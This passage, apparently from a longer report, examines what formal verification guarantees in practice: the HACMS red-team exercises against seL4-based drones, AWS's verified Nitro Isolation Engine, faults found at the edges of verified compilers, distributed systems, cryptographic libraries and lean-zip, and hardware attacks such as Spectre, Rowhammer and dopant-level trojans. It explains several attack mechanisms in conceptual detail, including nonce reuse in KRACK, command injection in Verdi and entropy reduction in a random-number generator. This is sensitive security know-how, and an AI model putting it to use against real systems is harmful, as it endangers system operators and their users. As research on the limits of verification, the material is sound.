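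DARPA first hired professional penetration testers, known as the red team, to attack the original vehicles. They had six weeks with the vehicles, the documentation and the source code, and found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They could connect to the quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and fly the quadcopter themselves. By 2013 they had compromised the Little Bird so thoroughly that they could have crashed it or sent it anywhere.

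### Attacks from outside and from inside

The researchers worked in three phases of 18 months each, and the red team returned to attack the results. In the first phase, the researchers gave the quadcopter a slightly more powerful processor and replaced much of its software. They rewrote the flight control and ground communication software in Ivory, a programming language that rules out memory errors. The new software contained about 80,000 lines of what Fisher and colleagues call high-assurance code. It lacked about a fifth of the original's ability to follow GPS waypoints.

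The researchers proved that the new quadcopter is memory-safe and that it drops every malformed or unauthenticated message. They also proved that the motor controller eventually acts on every valid message that arrives, though an attacker can still jam the radio so that no message arrives. The red team again had six weeks with full documentation and failed to break in, and a penetration tester at DARPA called the quadcopter probably "the most secure UAV on the planet".

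The second phase was a harder test. The quadcopter now had two computers, like the Little Bird. One flew the vehicle, and the other, the mission computer, handled communication and flight plans. The researchers deliberately installed unverified software on the mission computer, a vision program running on Linux with access to the camera and WiFi drivers. seL4 kept this software in a separate partition from the security-critical code. Boeing's engineers arranged the Little Bird's software similarly.

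This time the red team got root access (full administrator rights) to the Linux partition, simulating an attacker who had already broken into the camera software. After six weeks they had neither broken in from outside nor escaped from the partition. In one test they destroyed the vision program from inside the partition while the quadcopter was flying, but the flight functions kept working. When the Little Bird flew with the new software, its safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

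In the third phase, the researchers gave both aircraft a verified monitor that keeps them inside a defined area whatever the rest of the software does. In the final test, in February 2017, the Little Bird flew a course near Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot on board. During the flight, malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick inserted during maintenance attacked the mission computer. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect flight safety, and the pilot never touched the controls.

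### How much of the result came from proof

The researchers changed much more of the quadcopter than they proved correct, though the red team's failure is often the first thing that supporters of formal verification mention. The original quadcopter had no security at all. Fisher and colleagues suggest that its makers were probably more worried about an owner losing control than about a stranger taking over. The first takeover exploited this lack of security, and a routine check on who was sending commands would have stopped it without any proof. Memory safety came from the choice of programming language, as it does with Rust.

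Fisher and colleagues describe the code in the protected partition as verified. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* allows a closer look at what that meant for the Little Bird's mission computer:

| Part | Basis for trusting it |
|---|---|
| seL4 kernel | Machine-checked proof of functional correctness |
| Division into partitions | Automatically generated proof that the configuration matches the design; the program that sets it up has a proof only as a model |
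| Messages between components | Generated proofs for one of several kinds of connection |
| Communication, cryptography and mission control | Written in Ivory, so free of memory errors, but without a proof of functional correctness |
| Network component | Carefully written C code and existing libraries |
| Camera partition | None; the design treats it as hostile |

The network component could be weak because the design encrypted the messages passing through it, so an intruder there could disrupt traffic but not forge a command. seL4's developers say that the argument combining all the parts into a claim about the whole helicopter was informal.

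Proof mattered most in the test with root access. An attacker with administrator rights inside a partition can send the kernel any request, and a single mistake in the kernel's 10,000 lines of C might have let them escape the partition. The proof of functional correctness excludes such mistakes in the C code it covers. But the integrity theorem, which states that a component cannot change what it has no permission to change, did not cover this use of the kernel. Running Linux in a virtual machine requires hypervisor mode, for which the developers had proved only functional correctness by 2018. An integrity proof for that mode came years later, on 64-bit Arm. The proofs also assume that no device misuses its direct access to memory, and the Linux partition controlled real devices.

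How much the attackers could do from inside the partition depended on the redesign. Before it, the mission computer ran one large program on Linux, so anyone who controlled the camera software could control everything else on the computer. Boeing's engineers split the program up, moved the important functions out of Linux and left only narrow connections between the parts. They did most of this work without verification researchers. Running the old program on a verified kernel would have protected nothing, because all the targets would have been in the same partition.

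HACMS never tested the new design on an unverified hypervisor, and the red team might have failed against that too. Heiser points to critical vulnerabilities in three commercial systems with small kernels, QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx, which is some reason to think that proof makes a difference. But those cases show only that unverified kernels can have such flaws, not that this team would have found one in six weeks.

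### What a failed attack is worth

In 2021 DARPA took a drone running seL4 to DEF CON, a large hacker conference, and invited people to steal it. Heiser reports that nobody compromised the system. He does not say how many people tried or how long they spent, so the result is hard to interpret. A public challenge attracts people with more varied skills than one hired team has. But a participant who knew of a serious flaw in a kernel that protects national security systems might keep it secret or sell it.

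A simple calculation shows why effort and skill matter. Let q be the probability, before the exercise, that the system has a flaw the rules would let someone exploit, and let d be the chance that the attackers find such a flaw if it exists. If they fail, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a flaw is there anyway:

q(1 − d) / (1 − qd)

Starting from q = 50%, the probability of a flaw falls to about 9% if a team with a 90% chance of finding it fails, but only to about 44% if the team had a 20% chance. A report that nobody broke in can therefore be strong evidence of security or almost none, depending on how likely the team was to find a flaw.

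HACMS is better evidence than the conference challenge because it offers some information about d. The red team had six weeks both before and after the rebuild, and the first time they broke into every vehicle. They were clearly good at finding ordinary flaws. Whatever flaws remained after the rebuild were probably harder to find, however, and success against an unprotected quadcopter says little about a team's chance of finding a subtle error in how a kernel handles caches. The crash that the developers fixed in 2026 was in every earlier version of seL4, so it already existed during HACMS. (It did not affect versions running in hypervisor mode, so the red team could not necessarily have used it.)

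The attacks also cannot be used to estimate a failure rate in the way that random trials can. If a machine runs without fault through 1,000 independent, randomly chosen trials, the upper limit on its failure rate is roughly 0.3%, with 95% confidence. Attackers choose their attempts deliberately and learn from each one, and a single success would be enough to defeat all later copies of the same system. The result also does not cover anything the rules excluded. The red team was not allowed to open the vehicles, tamper with the hardware or jam the radio, but a real enemy would use whichever of these was easiest.

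### Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out virtual machines, and several customers' machines often share one physical computer. A hypervisor keeps them apart. In December 2025 AWS announced the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small component written in Rust that takes over isolation in its hypervisor. AWS says the engine now runs on all instances with its own Graviton5 processor. InfoQ (2026), citing The New Stack, describes these as the first instances in a major public cloud with formally verified isolation.

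AWS's *Nitro Isolation Engine* explains that the engine controls a second set of translation tables in the processor. These tables convert the memory addresses a virtual machine uses into real ones, so the engine determines which memory each customer can reach.

Chong, Dockins and colleagues, who include members of the verification team, described the proofs in a talk at a 2026 conference on theorem proving. The models and proofs in Isabelle come to about 330,000 lines, up from about 260,000 at the announcement. They establish functional correctness and show that operations on one virtual machine do not affect the private state of another. For confidentiality, the theorem compares two states of the computer that differ only in a customer's secrets. In simplified form:

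s₁ ≈ s₂ ⟹ step(s₁) ≈ step(s₂)

Here ≈ means that an observer outside that customer's machine cannot tell the two states apart, except by information that the design releases on purpose. If each step preserves this relation, two states that look the same at the start will look the same after any number of steps.

The proofs do not yet cover the whole engine. Chong and colleagues list the proofs for power management, part of memory-fault handling and the core operations for managing virtual machines as finished. Proofs for managing interrupts and PCI devices, such as network cards, are still to come. AWS (2026) claimed "No logical errors in isolation enforcement" in slides presented to customers, and did not include this qualification in the listed claims. A customer who read only the slides might think the proof already covers device handling, where seL4's proofs also depend on an assumption.

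All these statements come from AWS or from people who worked on the proofs. That matters less for a machine-checked proof than for an ordinary security claim, provided that outsiders can check the proof. InfoQ (2026) reports that AWS has said it will give customers access to the code and proofs for review. Customers could then run Isabelle on the proofs, but they would still have to judge whether the specification matches their needs and whether the computers they rent run that code.

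### Cars, aircraft and compilers

seL4 is also in commercial products. Heiser lists electric cars from the Chinese manufacturer NIO, starting with the ONVO L60 in 2024, a system for communication between aircraft and the ground, and unnamed national security systems. He does not state which configuration each one uses. The seL4 Foundation calls the mixed-criticality version indispensable for uses such as cars, yet the first proof of its code came two years after the L60's launch, and only for RISC-V. If the car uses that version, it went on sale with an unverified kernel.

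CompCert, the verified C compiler in Parfait's tools, protects against a different kind of error, in which the compiler mistranslates a correct program. It accepts the subset of C that the aviation industry uses. It was on sale by 2017, and Fisher and colleagues reported that work was under way to qualify it under DO-178, the standard for aircraft software. They reported that its compiled code ran 12% slower than code from GCC at its second level of optimisation, which is often acceptable for flight-control programs. An aircraft program compiled with CompCert can still be wrong, because the compiler preserves any mistakes in the source code.

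A clean record in service is weaker evidence of security than it seems, because nobody knows how many skilled people tried to break in. Car attackers usually look for the easiest way in. Fisher and colleagues describe researchers who took over a car by playing a specially prepared song on its CD player. If other parts of a car are that weak, its verified kernel may go unattacked for years. Owners may also fail to notice a break-in, and operators of national security systems would rarely publish one.

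The Nitro Isolation Engine is much more exposed to attack. Anyone with a credit card can rent a virtual machine and run hostile code on it, which is the position the theorem assumes for an attacker. Other customers' data would be valuable, so people have a reason to try. A decade without an escape would be strong evidence that the isolation works, but the engine has been in general use only since June 2026.

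### A stronger exercise

The most useful addition to an exercise like HACMS would be a comparison between two versions of a vehicle or network gateway with the same design, one on a verified kernel and one on an ordinary kernel. Teams would attack both without knowing which was which. Any difference in the results would then be evidence about the effect of verification.

Fisher and colleagues describe an earlier test of compilers, in which John Regehr's tool Csmith generated random C programs to look for errors. In every compiler he tested except CompCert, it found errors in the middle stages, where most optimisation takes place. It found none there in CompCert after about six years of processor time, though it found some in parts that the proof did not then cover. This result is much easier to interpret than the red team's because all the compilers were given the same test, although random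 programs are not attackers.

Organisers could also measure the attackers' skill by planting realistic flaws in the system. If the teams found nine out of ten, their failure to break in through the verified part would be stronger evidence that it is secure than if they had found only two. Planted flaws would give only a rough estimate of d, since natural ones may be harder to find, but HACMS and the DEF CON challenge provide no such estimate.

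The rules of an attack exercise should let attackers test the assumptions as well as the theorems. HACMS did this in part by starting the red team inside the camera partition. Another round could give attackers a network card with hostile firmware and direct access to memory, and another could let them measure timing or open the case. Before each round, the designers should write down which attacks the theorem rules out and which are excluded only by its assumptions. A successful attack of the first kind would reveal an error in the proof or its model, while one of the second kind would show what the system's users need to protect by other means. Several independent teams should take part, with rewards that compete with what a buyer would pay for the flaw. The organisers should publish the hours worked and the methods tried.

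Such teams would now include AI systems. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* reports that Anthropic and its partners have used the company's model Claude Mythos Preview to identify more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in important software. seL4 has received a little of this kind of scrutiny. For version 17.0.0, released later in 2026, its developers audited the code that the proofs leave out, even in verified configurations, and fixed several security problems. The seL4 Foundation thanked Anthropic for reporting a number of them but does not state how Anthropic found them. It says the problems were in unverified configurations and in code outside the scope of the proofs.

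## Defects found in systems described as verified

Researchers have also searched verified software for faults directly. A failed attack shows only that nobody got in, but a fault has a cause, and the cause shows which part of a guarantee failed. The general form of a guarantee, A ⟹ Beh(M) ⊆ Beh(S), suggests four places to look:

- the proved part, where a fault would mean that proved code breaks the property proved about it
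- the specification S or the formal model M, which may not match what people want or how the machine behaves
- unproved code at the edge of the proved part, such as a program that reads files, which has to behave as the assumptions A require
- the tools, which may report a proof as checked when it is not

### Random programs against a verified compiler

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes the test in which Csmith found no errors in the middle stages of CompCert, the verified C compiler. Csmith writes a random C program that ends by printing a checksum of its variables. The testers compile the program with several compilers, run each compiled version and compare the checksums. If one differs from the rest, the compiler that produced it is probably wrong. This works only if the program has a single correct result. The C standard leaves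 a program's behaviour undefined in 191 situations and lets the compiler choose in another 52, so Csmith must ensure that none of them affects the result.

In three years the team reported more than 325 faults in 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. CompCert was no exception. Six of its faults were in the front end, which nobody had verified, and one of them affected a function with this single line:

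return -1 <= (1 && x);

The function compares −1 with the expression 1 && x, which is always 0 or 1. Since −1 is smaller than both, the function should always return 1. CompCert compared the numbers as unsigned, which turned −1 into 4,294,967,295, so the function returned 0.

Two more faults arose because CompCert's formal model of the PowerPC processor omitted a limit on one instruction. The instruction reserves memory for a function's temporary data, and its 16-bit size field allows at most 32,768 bytes, but CompCert produced one to reserve 44,432. CompCert's developers had expected the assembler, the next tool in the chain, to reject such values. It did, so no faulty program resulted. The team also found a handful of inputs that crashed CompCert.

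Csmith found no errors in CompCert's middle stages, which its proofs cover. This result is more informative than one from a general test, because the team had tuned Csmith to reach that part of a compiler. CompCert's main developer then extended the proofs to the part of the front end that had failed. By early 2011, Csmith could no longer make the development version produce wrong code. This result applies only to the kind of C that Csmith generated at the time, which had no floating-point numbers, strings, recursion or function pointers.

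### Three verified distributed systems

A distributed system runs on several computers that have to agree with each other. One example is a database that keeps copies on three servers in case one fails. The protocols are hard to get right because messages can arrive late, twice or not at all, and a server can crash at any moment. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They read the code and the specifications, and disturbed the network and the disk with a fuzzer, a program that feeds software random or damaged input. When they found a fault in one system, they looked for it in the others.

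"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports 16 faults. Eleven were in the shim layer, the code that connects the proved program to the network and the disk. In Verdi, one of the systems studied, clients send commands as text separated by spaces and line breaks. The server did not distinguish these separators from spaces and line breaks in the client's own data. A client that asked for one entry could therefore hide a second command inside the entry's name, and the server carried out both. After that, the server's replies did not match the requests. Verdi's theorem remained true because it covers only how the program handles the commands that the shim layer passes on.

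Other faults in this layer came from assumptions that did not hold in the real environment. Chapar's algorithms assume a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates through a service that can lose or duplicate packets. Verdi saved its data to disk after every 1,000 events and erased the old copy before the new one was safely stored, so a crash between those steps destroyed both. Nine of the eleven faults could make a server crash or hang, which is serious in systems meant to keep a service running.

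Two faults were in specifications. IronFleet's server recognises repeated requests and carries each out only once. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this by changing seven lines, and the altered server still passed verification. A bank's server that met the specification could make the same payment twice. IronFleet's developers confirmed that the specification did not require the server to detect repeated requests, but they did not consider this a fault, because they use a different definition of the property they proved. They added a comment to the code to make this clear. In Chapar, a check in an example program repeated the condition under which it ran, so it could never fail.

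The remaining three faults were in the tools. If the solver crashed, the program that managed IronFleet's proofs accepted any code as verified, even code asserting that false is true. The solver shipped with IronFleet did crash, because it was packaged with incompatible libraries. Separately, if a user interrupted the verifier, it reported that it had found no errors. None of these faults was in the part of the verifier that reasons about proofs.

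Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the study and searched specifically for mistakes in the protocols, but found none. A year of bug reports for four unverified systems contained 12 faults in the same kind of code, with at least one in each system. The closest thing to a fault in the proved part was a crash in Verdi, in code that Coq had generated from verified source. When a server had missed more than 500,000 entries, a function that called itself once per entry overflowed the stack. As in Bentley's proof of binary search, the model left out a limit that the real machine has. Verdi's proof only rules out wrong results, so the crash did not contradict it.

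Fonseca and colleagues attribute the absence of protocol faults to redundancy. A wrong program passes verification only if the specification or the tools contain a matching mistake. Suppose one function in 20 contains a mistake, and one such mistake in 50 has a match. Then one function in 1,000 is wrong and still passes. The benefit is smaller if the same person writes the program and the specification, because a single misunderstanding can put the same mistake in both.

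### KRACK and the definition of security

A network's specification can also omit a property that its security depends on. On a Wi-Fi network that uses the WPA2 standard, every connection starts with four messages in which a device and an access point agree on a fresh key. In 2017, Vanhoef and Piessens published an attack on this handshake, known as KRACK, in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*. The handshake was 14 years old, and until then the only known attack on it was guessing the password. Researchers had also proved in 2005 that the key stays secret (Vanhoef's slides for a Wi-Fi Alliance meeting, 2017), and a separate proof covered the encryption that uses the key.

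When the third message of the handshake arrives, the device installs the key and starts to encrypt. It gives each packet a number, called a nonce, which must never repeat under the same key. Radio messages often get lost, so an access point that receives no answer sends the third message again. An attacker can force this by blocking the answer. The device then reinstalls the same key and restarts the numbering, so nonces repeat.

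The encryption computes a stream of bits from the key K and the nonce n and combines it with the packet. If two packets p and p′ have the same nonce, an eavesdropper receives:

c = p ⊕ stream(K, n)

c′ = p′ ⊕ stream(K, n)

XORing the two ciphertexts gives c ⊕ c′ = p ⊕ p′, because the identical keystreams cancel out. Many network messages have predictable contents, and an attacker who can guess one packet obtains the other without learning the key. According to a version of the paper for the Black Hat conference, an attacker can decrypt packets under one of the encryption protocols a network might use, and can also forge them under two others.

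KRACK contradicted neither proof. The key remained secret, and the encryption had been proved secure only if no nonce repeats. That condition depended on each device installing a key only once, which nobody had proved. The two theorems together therefore did not prove the connection secure, for the same reason that the theorems about parts of the valve link do not prove that link secure.

Wei Dai, who had worked in cryptography, commented in 2024 on *Provably Safe AI*, the list that proposes the demonstrators. He feared that researchers would prove a design safe and later find that the proof was wrong or used a wrong definition of safety. He wrote that both happen often in cryptography, even after decades of work on such proofs. KRACK supports only his point about definitions, because the properties that people had proved were true but not enough for security. Machine checking reduces the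 risk of wrong proofs, provided that someone runs the checker.

Definitions can improve, however. *Modelling of 802.11 4-Way handshake attacks and analysis of security properties* uses Tamarin to check whether each known attack on the handshake breaks a required property or shows that the required properties are insufficient. Other researchers later built a Tamarin model of WPA2 in which the attacker can exploit repeated nonces. The model is vulnerable to KRACK without countermeasures, but the researchers proved that adding them protects it against KRACK and a larger class of attacks. The work took about 12 person-months, much of it spent understanding the standard.

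The correction came only after the KRACK attack, twelve years after the proof. Manufacturers can repair a camera or a network link once someone finds such a gap, but Dai was mainly concerned with proofs that an artificial general intelligence is safe. He expected these to be much harder to get right than proofs about cryptography, and did not think there would be decades to refine them. Omohundro answered that the work should start with simpler rules for existing infrastructure, proved robust against stated classes of attack, and that working out those classes is part of the task. KRACK shows that this is difficult even for a protocol of four messages.

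### The dispute over libcrux

Libcrux, a Rust cryptographic library from the company Cryspen, includes code from HACL*, the library used in Parfait, and newer quantum-resistant algorithms. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (5 February 2026) reported vulnerabilities in libcrux and related libraries, which according to the post Cryspen had advertised with "the highest level of assurance". A week later, Bhargavan (2026) replied for Cryspen in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" so far, and that libcrux was still a pre-release that Cryspen had not fully verified.

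Symbolic Software, cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi's firm, replied the same day, listing three faults that it considered to be in the verified code. The firm later released a competitor to one of Cryspen's libraries, so it is not neutral, but anyone can check its claims against the public code. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) now lists 13 vulnerabilities, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs.

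The nine faults in unverified code had the more serious consequences. A byte-order mistake made the messaging app Signal fail to decrypt some messages. In a related library, hpke-rs, a 32-bit message counter returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, so nonces repeated as they did in KRACK. With one common cipher, this lets an attacker forge messages. Two other faults were in the code that checks signatures under the ML-DSA standard, and one made a required security check ineffective. Symbolic Software reported that Cryspen fixed both in March and credited their discoverer.

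One of the other four shows how a specification can be wrong while the program is right. ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on a secret key, shortens certain numbers to d bits and later expands them again. To expand a number y, a program multiplies it by 3,329, divides by 2^d and rounds to the nearest whole number. It can round by adding half the divisor before it divides and discards the fraction. But the specification in libcrux added half of 3,329, which is correct only for the shortening step:

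The standard: ⌊(3329·y + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d⌋

The specification in libcrux: ⌊(3329·y + 1664) / 2^d⌋

For d = 4 and y = 1, the standard gives 208 and the specification gives 312. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026), which calls Cryspen "CE Labs", states that the two formulas disagree on every input for all five values of d it lists. They do for four of those values, but for d = 11 they disagree on only 640 of the 2,048 inputs.

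The program used the correct formula, so a complete proof that it matched the specification would have failed and exposed the mistake in the specification. But according to Symbolic Software, Cryspen's build settings made the proof tool accept that part without checking it, while the project's documentation listed it as fully verified. The unchecked parts contained two more faults. The specification of encryption added two quantities in different mathematical representations, like adding miles to kilometres. A lemma (an intermediate step in a proof) stated that certain 12-bit numbers, which range from 0 to 4,095, fit into a single bit, apparently because someone had copied a line from the proof for one-bit numbers without changing it.

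The fourth fault was in a description of how a processor's fast multiplication instruction works. The proofs for the fast version of ML-DSA used this description as an axiom. Because the axiom was false, the proofs did not establish that the code was correct.

None of the 13 faults was in running code that a completed proof covered, so Bhargavan's statement about verified code is defensible. But anyone who relied on Cryspen's documentation would have believed that a proof connected the ML-KEM code to the standard. If Symbolic Software describes the build settings correctly, nobody had checked that proof, and the specification did not match the standard. Bhargavan also writes that Cryspen accepts a change only after all the code passes verification, but Symbolic Software found no automated run that checked the skipped parts.

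This kind of problem is easier to look for than a mistake in the mathematics. An auditor can turn on full checking, rebuild the proofs and list every statement the tool accepted without proof. Kobeissi also examined AWS's verified cryptographic library and found the same types of failure. The projects differed in how clearly they documented what they had proved and whether they ran the proofs automatically.

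### A compression library proved correct in Lean

In 2026, AI agents converted zlib, a widely used compression library written in C, into a Lean program called lean-zip and proved it correct. One of the main theorems is:

(data is smaller than 1 gigabyte) ⟹ decompress(compress(data)) = data

The version that Lean's developers (2026) presented in June replaces the one-gigabyte limit with one the user chooses. The theorem rules out corrupted data but does not prove that lean-zip compresses anything, since compression and decompression functions that returned their input unchanged would also satisfy it. The test suite that lean-zip passed therefore provides evidence that the theorem cannot. The theorem also applies only to data that lean-zip itself compressed, whereas an attacker would send a file made some other way.

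kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an experiment with such files. The blog's author gave lean-zip to a Claude agent with the theorems and documentation removed, so that the agent would not give up on learning that the code was verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, which executed the program 105.8 million times. It also wrote 48 files by hand, modelled on known attacks on zlib.

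The agent found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it did find that a 156-byte ZIP file could crash the program if it listed the size of its contents as several exabytes. The code that reads ZIP files tried to reserve that much memory without first checking the file's actual size. The AI agents that wrote lean-zip had not proved anything about this code.

The agent found a more serious fault in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. If a file's stated size is 2^64 − 1, the largest 64-bit number, the sum is 2^64 + 23, which wraps round to 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and tries to read the whole file into them. This is the same kind of mistake as the binary search bug. lean-zip's proofs assume that the runtime is correct, so they did not rule out the fault, which affected every version of Lean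 4 up to that time.

The clean result for lean-zip's own code is only partial evidence of the proofs' value. The agent attributed it to Lean's type system, which prevents many memory errors even in programs without theorems. An unverified Lean version of zlib might have done equally well in this test, as the code in Ivory might have in the helicopter. To test the value of the proofs, someone would have to look for data that changes when it is compressed and decompressed, and compare the results with those of an unverified version.

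A fault in Lean's handling of proofs became public in September 2026. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a very short bogus proof of the theorem that Lean marked as checked, whereas Anthropic's complete proof has 13 million lines. The fault affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1, and a test release of the next version includes a fix. People who depend on a proof can protect themselves by also checking it with other kernels, the programs that check proofs. Lean's developers list several that were written independently, so an error in one is unlikely to be in all of them.

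### Most faults are at the edges

The faults in these cases are not spread evenly, so they do not show that verified software is as faulty as any other software. The table counts them by place. It leaves out the crashes of CompCert itself because Yang and colleagues give no exact number or place for them.

| System | Proved part | Specification or formal model | Unproved code at the edge | Tools |
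|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar | 0 | 2 | 11 | 3 |
| WPA2 handshake | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Libcrux and hpke-rs | 0 | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| Lean-zip | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Of these 40 faults, 28 were at the edge, including the fault in Lean's runtime and the crash in Verdi's generated code, which Fonseca and colleagues also count there. The false lemma in libcrux counts as a fault in the tools because they accepted it unchecked. Researchers deliberately looked for faults in the proved parts of the compiler and the distributed systems, so the zeros in the first column are stronger evidence for these than for the others. WPA2's zero means only that the attack did not contradict the proofs. No one in these studies looked for leaks through the processor.

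Supporters of verification argue that a proof reduces the amount of code people have to inspect. HACL* is the best example. It contains 135,000 lines of C and assembly generated from verified source, and 1,800 lines of unproved C. Bhargavan, one of its developers, reports that in nine years of use the developers twice found a mistake in a specification, and that users more often found faults in the unproved C. Reviewers can concentrate on those 1,800 lines and the specifications, though they still have to trust the compilers and the proof tools.

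Fonseca and colleagues found the 16 faults in unproved code that was only a few hundred lines long in a typical system. Their tests for this code detected 13 of them without testing the proved parts. They found no faults in the shim layer of IronFleet, which had the fewest unproved components of the three systems. This suggests that extending the proofs to more components would remove more faults, as it did for CompCert's front end.

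A fault in the small unverified edge of a system can matter more than thousands of lines of correct code, because attackers can choose where to look. In the command injection against Verdi, the attacker only had to send a request. The Nikon camera's flaw was in a documented function that read a file from a memory card. In a network link built from the verified version of WireGuard, the edge would include the key setup code, which the proofs don't cover. Reviewers can focus on the edge only if they know where it is, and the documentation of libcrux described some unchecked parts as verified.

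Testing can also reveal gaps in specifications. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that randomly damages a program, for example by deleting a statement, and then reruns the verifier. If the damaged program passes, the specification may not require something that the program does. In three IronFleet functions, the tool took an average of 18 to about 8,000 attempts, depending on the function, to disable the check for repeated requests and still pass verification. The designers of a verified camera could use the same method by deleting the step that compares a frame's hash. If the proof still passed, they would know that the specification did not protect that frame.

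### Why there is no defect rate for verified software

These studies do not show how many faults verification prevents. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of defect rates in verified and unverified systems that do the same job and were developed and tested in similar ways.

Comparing fault rates calculated from the published numbers would be misleading. Fonseca and colleagues found 16 faults in about 108,000 lines of verified systems, or 0.15 per thousand lines. Their sample of bug reports from the four unverified systems contained 555 faults in about 812,000 lines, or 0.68 per thousand. But many of the lines in the verified systems are proofs, which never run. The unverified systems also had many more features and many users who reported problems, while the verified ones were prototypes that a few researchers examined. For these reasons, Fonseca and colleagues explicitly decline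 to compare the totals.

Lean-zip and the C version of zlib are also hard to compare. 7ASecurity's *Pentest Report* on the C library lists five vulnerabilities. At least three involve memory errors, including the only one rated high. Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) reports that an AI system found further bugs in the C version. Lean-zip did better in its own test, but the testers and methods were different, and some of the C library's faults were in functions that a rewrite could leave out. The vulnerability rated high, for example, was in an old function for writing formatted text.

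In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Jones (2017) argued that Fonseca and colleagues should have compared verified systems with systems whose developers had used other ways of finding faults. He asked which technique produces the most reliable software for the same resources. A team that spends two years on proofs could have spent them on testing and review.

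The compiler study gives some idea of what testing can achieve without a proof. In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues compiled a million random programs with successive versions of GCC and LLVM. The share that LLVM translated wrongly fell from about one in 500 in version 1.9 to one in 500,000 in version 2.8. LLVM's developers achieved this partly by fixing faults that Csmith had found, so the improvement may be smaller for programs unlike those Csmith generates. CompCert's theorem, by contrast, covers every program in the subset of C that the compiler accepts.

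## Hardware leaks, physical tampering and supply chains

A proof about software usually models the processor only by its instruction set, which many chips can implement. Suppose one chip always multiplies in a single clock cycle and another takes longer for large numbers, but both return the same products. Any theorem that follows from the instruction set alone is true of both chips, so it cannot show that a program's running time doesn't reveal a secret.

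A timing leak doesn't contradict the theorem or violate its assumptions, because the theorem doesn't cover timing. Other physical problems do violate the assumptions: an electrical disturbance can make a chip briefly deviate from its instruction set, and a factory can deliver a chip that never matched its design. In both cases the theorem doesn't apply to the machine.

### Spectre

When a program reaches a branch, a fast processor often predicts which way it will go and starts executing that path. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, leaving the registers and memory as the instruction set requires. But the discarded work may have moved data into the cache, a small, fast memory, and later reads of that data take less time. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Horn and colleagues, 2019) showed that attackers can use these timing differences to recover secrets. The problem became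 public in January 2018 and affected processors from Intel, AMD and Arm.

A program may check that a position lies inside a list before reading it. A proof of functional correctness can show that the program never reads outside the list, and under the instruction set this is true. But if the processor wrongly guesses the result of the check, it may read outside the list anyway and leave a trace in the cache of what it read. A more careful proof in the same model would not rule this out, because the model includes neither guesses nor a cache.

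Intel and AMD have patched the known variants, but *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026), which supports using their security technology to protect academic integrity, accepts that "undiscovered vulnerabilities cannot be ruled out".

### Rowhammer

A computer's main memory stores bits as small electric charges in rows of cells. Accessing one row very often can drain charge from neighbouring rows and change their bits. Kim, Daly and colleagues found this effect, now known as Rowhammer, in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested (*Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, 2014). In 2015 Google's security researchers used it to gain control of a Linux kernel through an ordinary program.

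A program that only reads its own memory obeys seL4's integrity policy at every step, yet on vulnerable memory it could change a bit that belongs to the kernel. The seL4 developers' example of a cosmic ray involves the same failed assumption, but a random change is very unlikely to hit the one bit that matters, because eight gigabytes of memory hold about 69 billion bits. An attacker, however, can repeat the disturbance and influence where it occurs.

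Memory makers responded by adding circuits that restore the charge in rows near a heavily used one. This protection worked against the patterns of use its designers had considered, but Frigo and colleagues (2020) found others that defeated it in 13 of 42 modules, and Jattke and colleagues (2022) defeated it in all 40 modules they tested.

A proof could cover part of the problem. Suppose a memory controller counts how often a program activates each row and restores the neighbours in time. Its designers would want to rely on this statement:

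(no row reaches T activations before its neighbours are restored) ⟹ no bit changes

Engineers can prove that the controller keeps every row's activation count below T. That this prevents bit flips is a claim about physics, and T has to be measured. It was about 139,000 in the 2014 study, but Kim, Patel and colleagues (2020) found a chip in which 9,600 activations were enough. Designers could allow for such a decline by choosing a much lower T. However, *RowPress* (Luo and colleagues, 2023) reports that keeping a row open for longer reduces the number of activations needed by a factor of ten to a hundred under realistic conditions. In extreme cases, a single activation flipped a bit. No choice of T would have been safe, because the statement doesn't account for how long a row stays open.

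### A chip that differs from its design

Many chip designers pay another company to make their chips. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2013), in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, examined what a dishonest manufacturer could hide. Dopants are impurities that determine how a transistor conducts. Altering them in a few transistors can fix a signal permanently at 0 or 1 without adding any transistors or wires, so the chip still looks right in ordinary microscope images of its layers.

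Becker and colleagues applied the idea to the published design of the random-number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Each output should depend on 128 unpredictable bits, which allow about 3.4 × 10^38 possibilities. Their change reduces the 128 bits to a number the attacker chooses. If that number is 32, about 4.3 billion possibilities remain, and a computer can try them all. The output still passes the chip's own self-test and standard statistical tests of randomness. Becker and colleagues studied a design and did not claim that anyone had altered real Intel chips.

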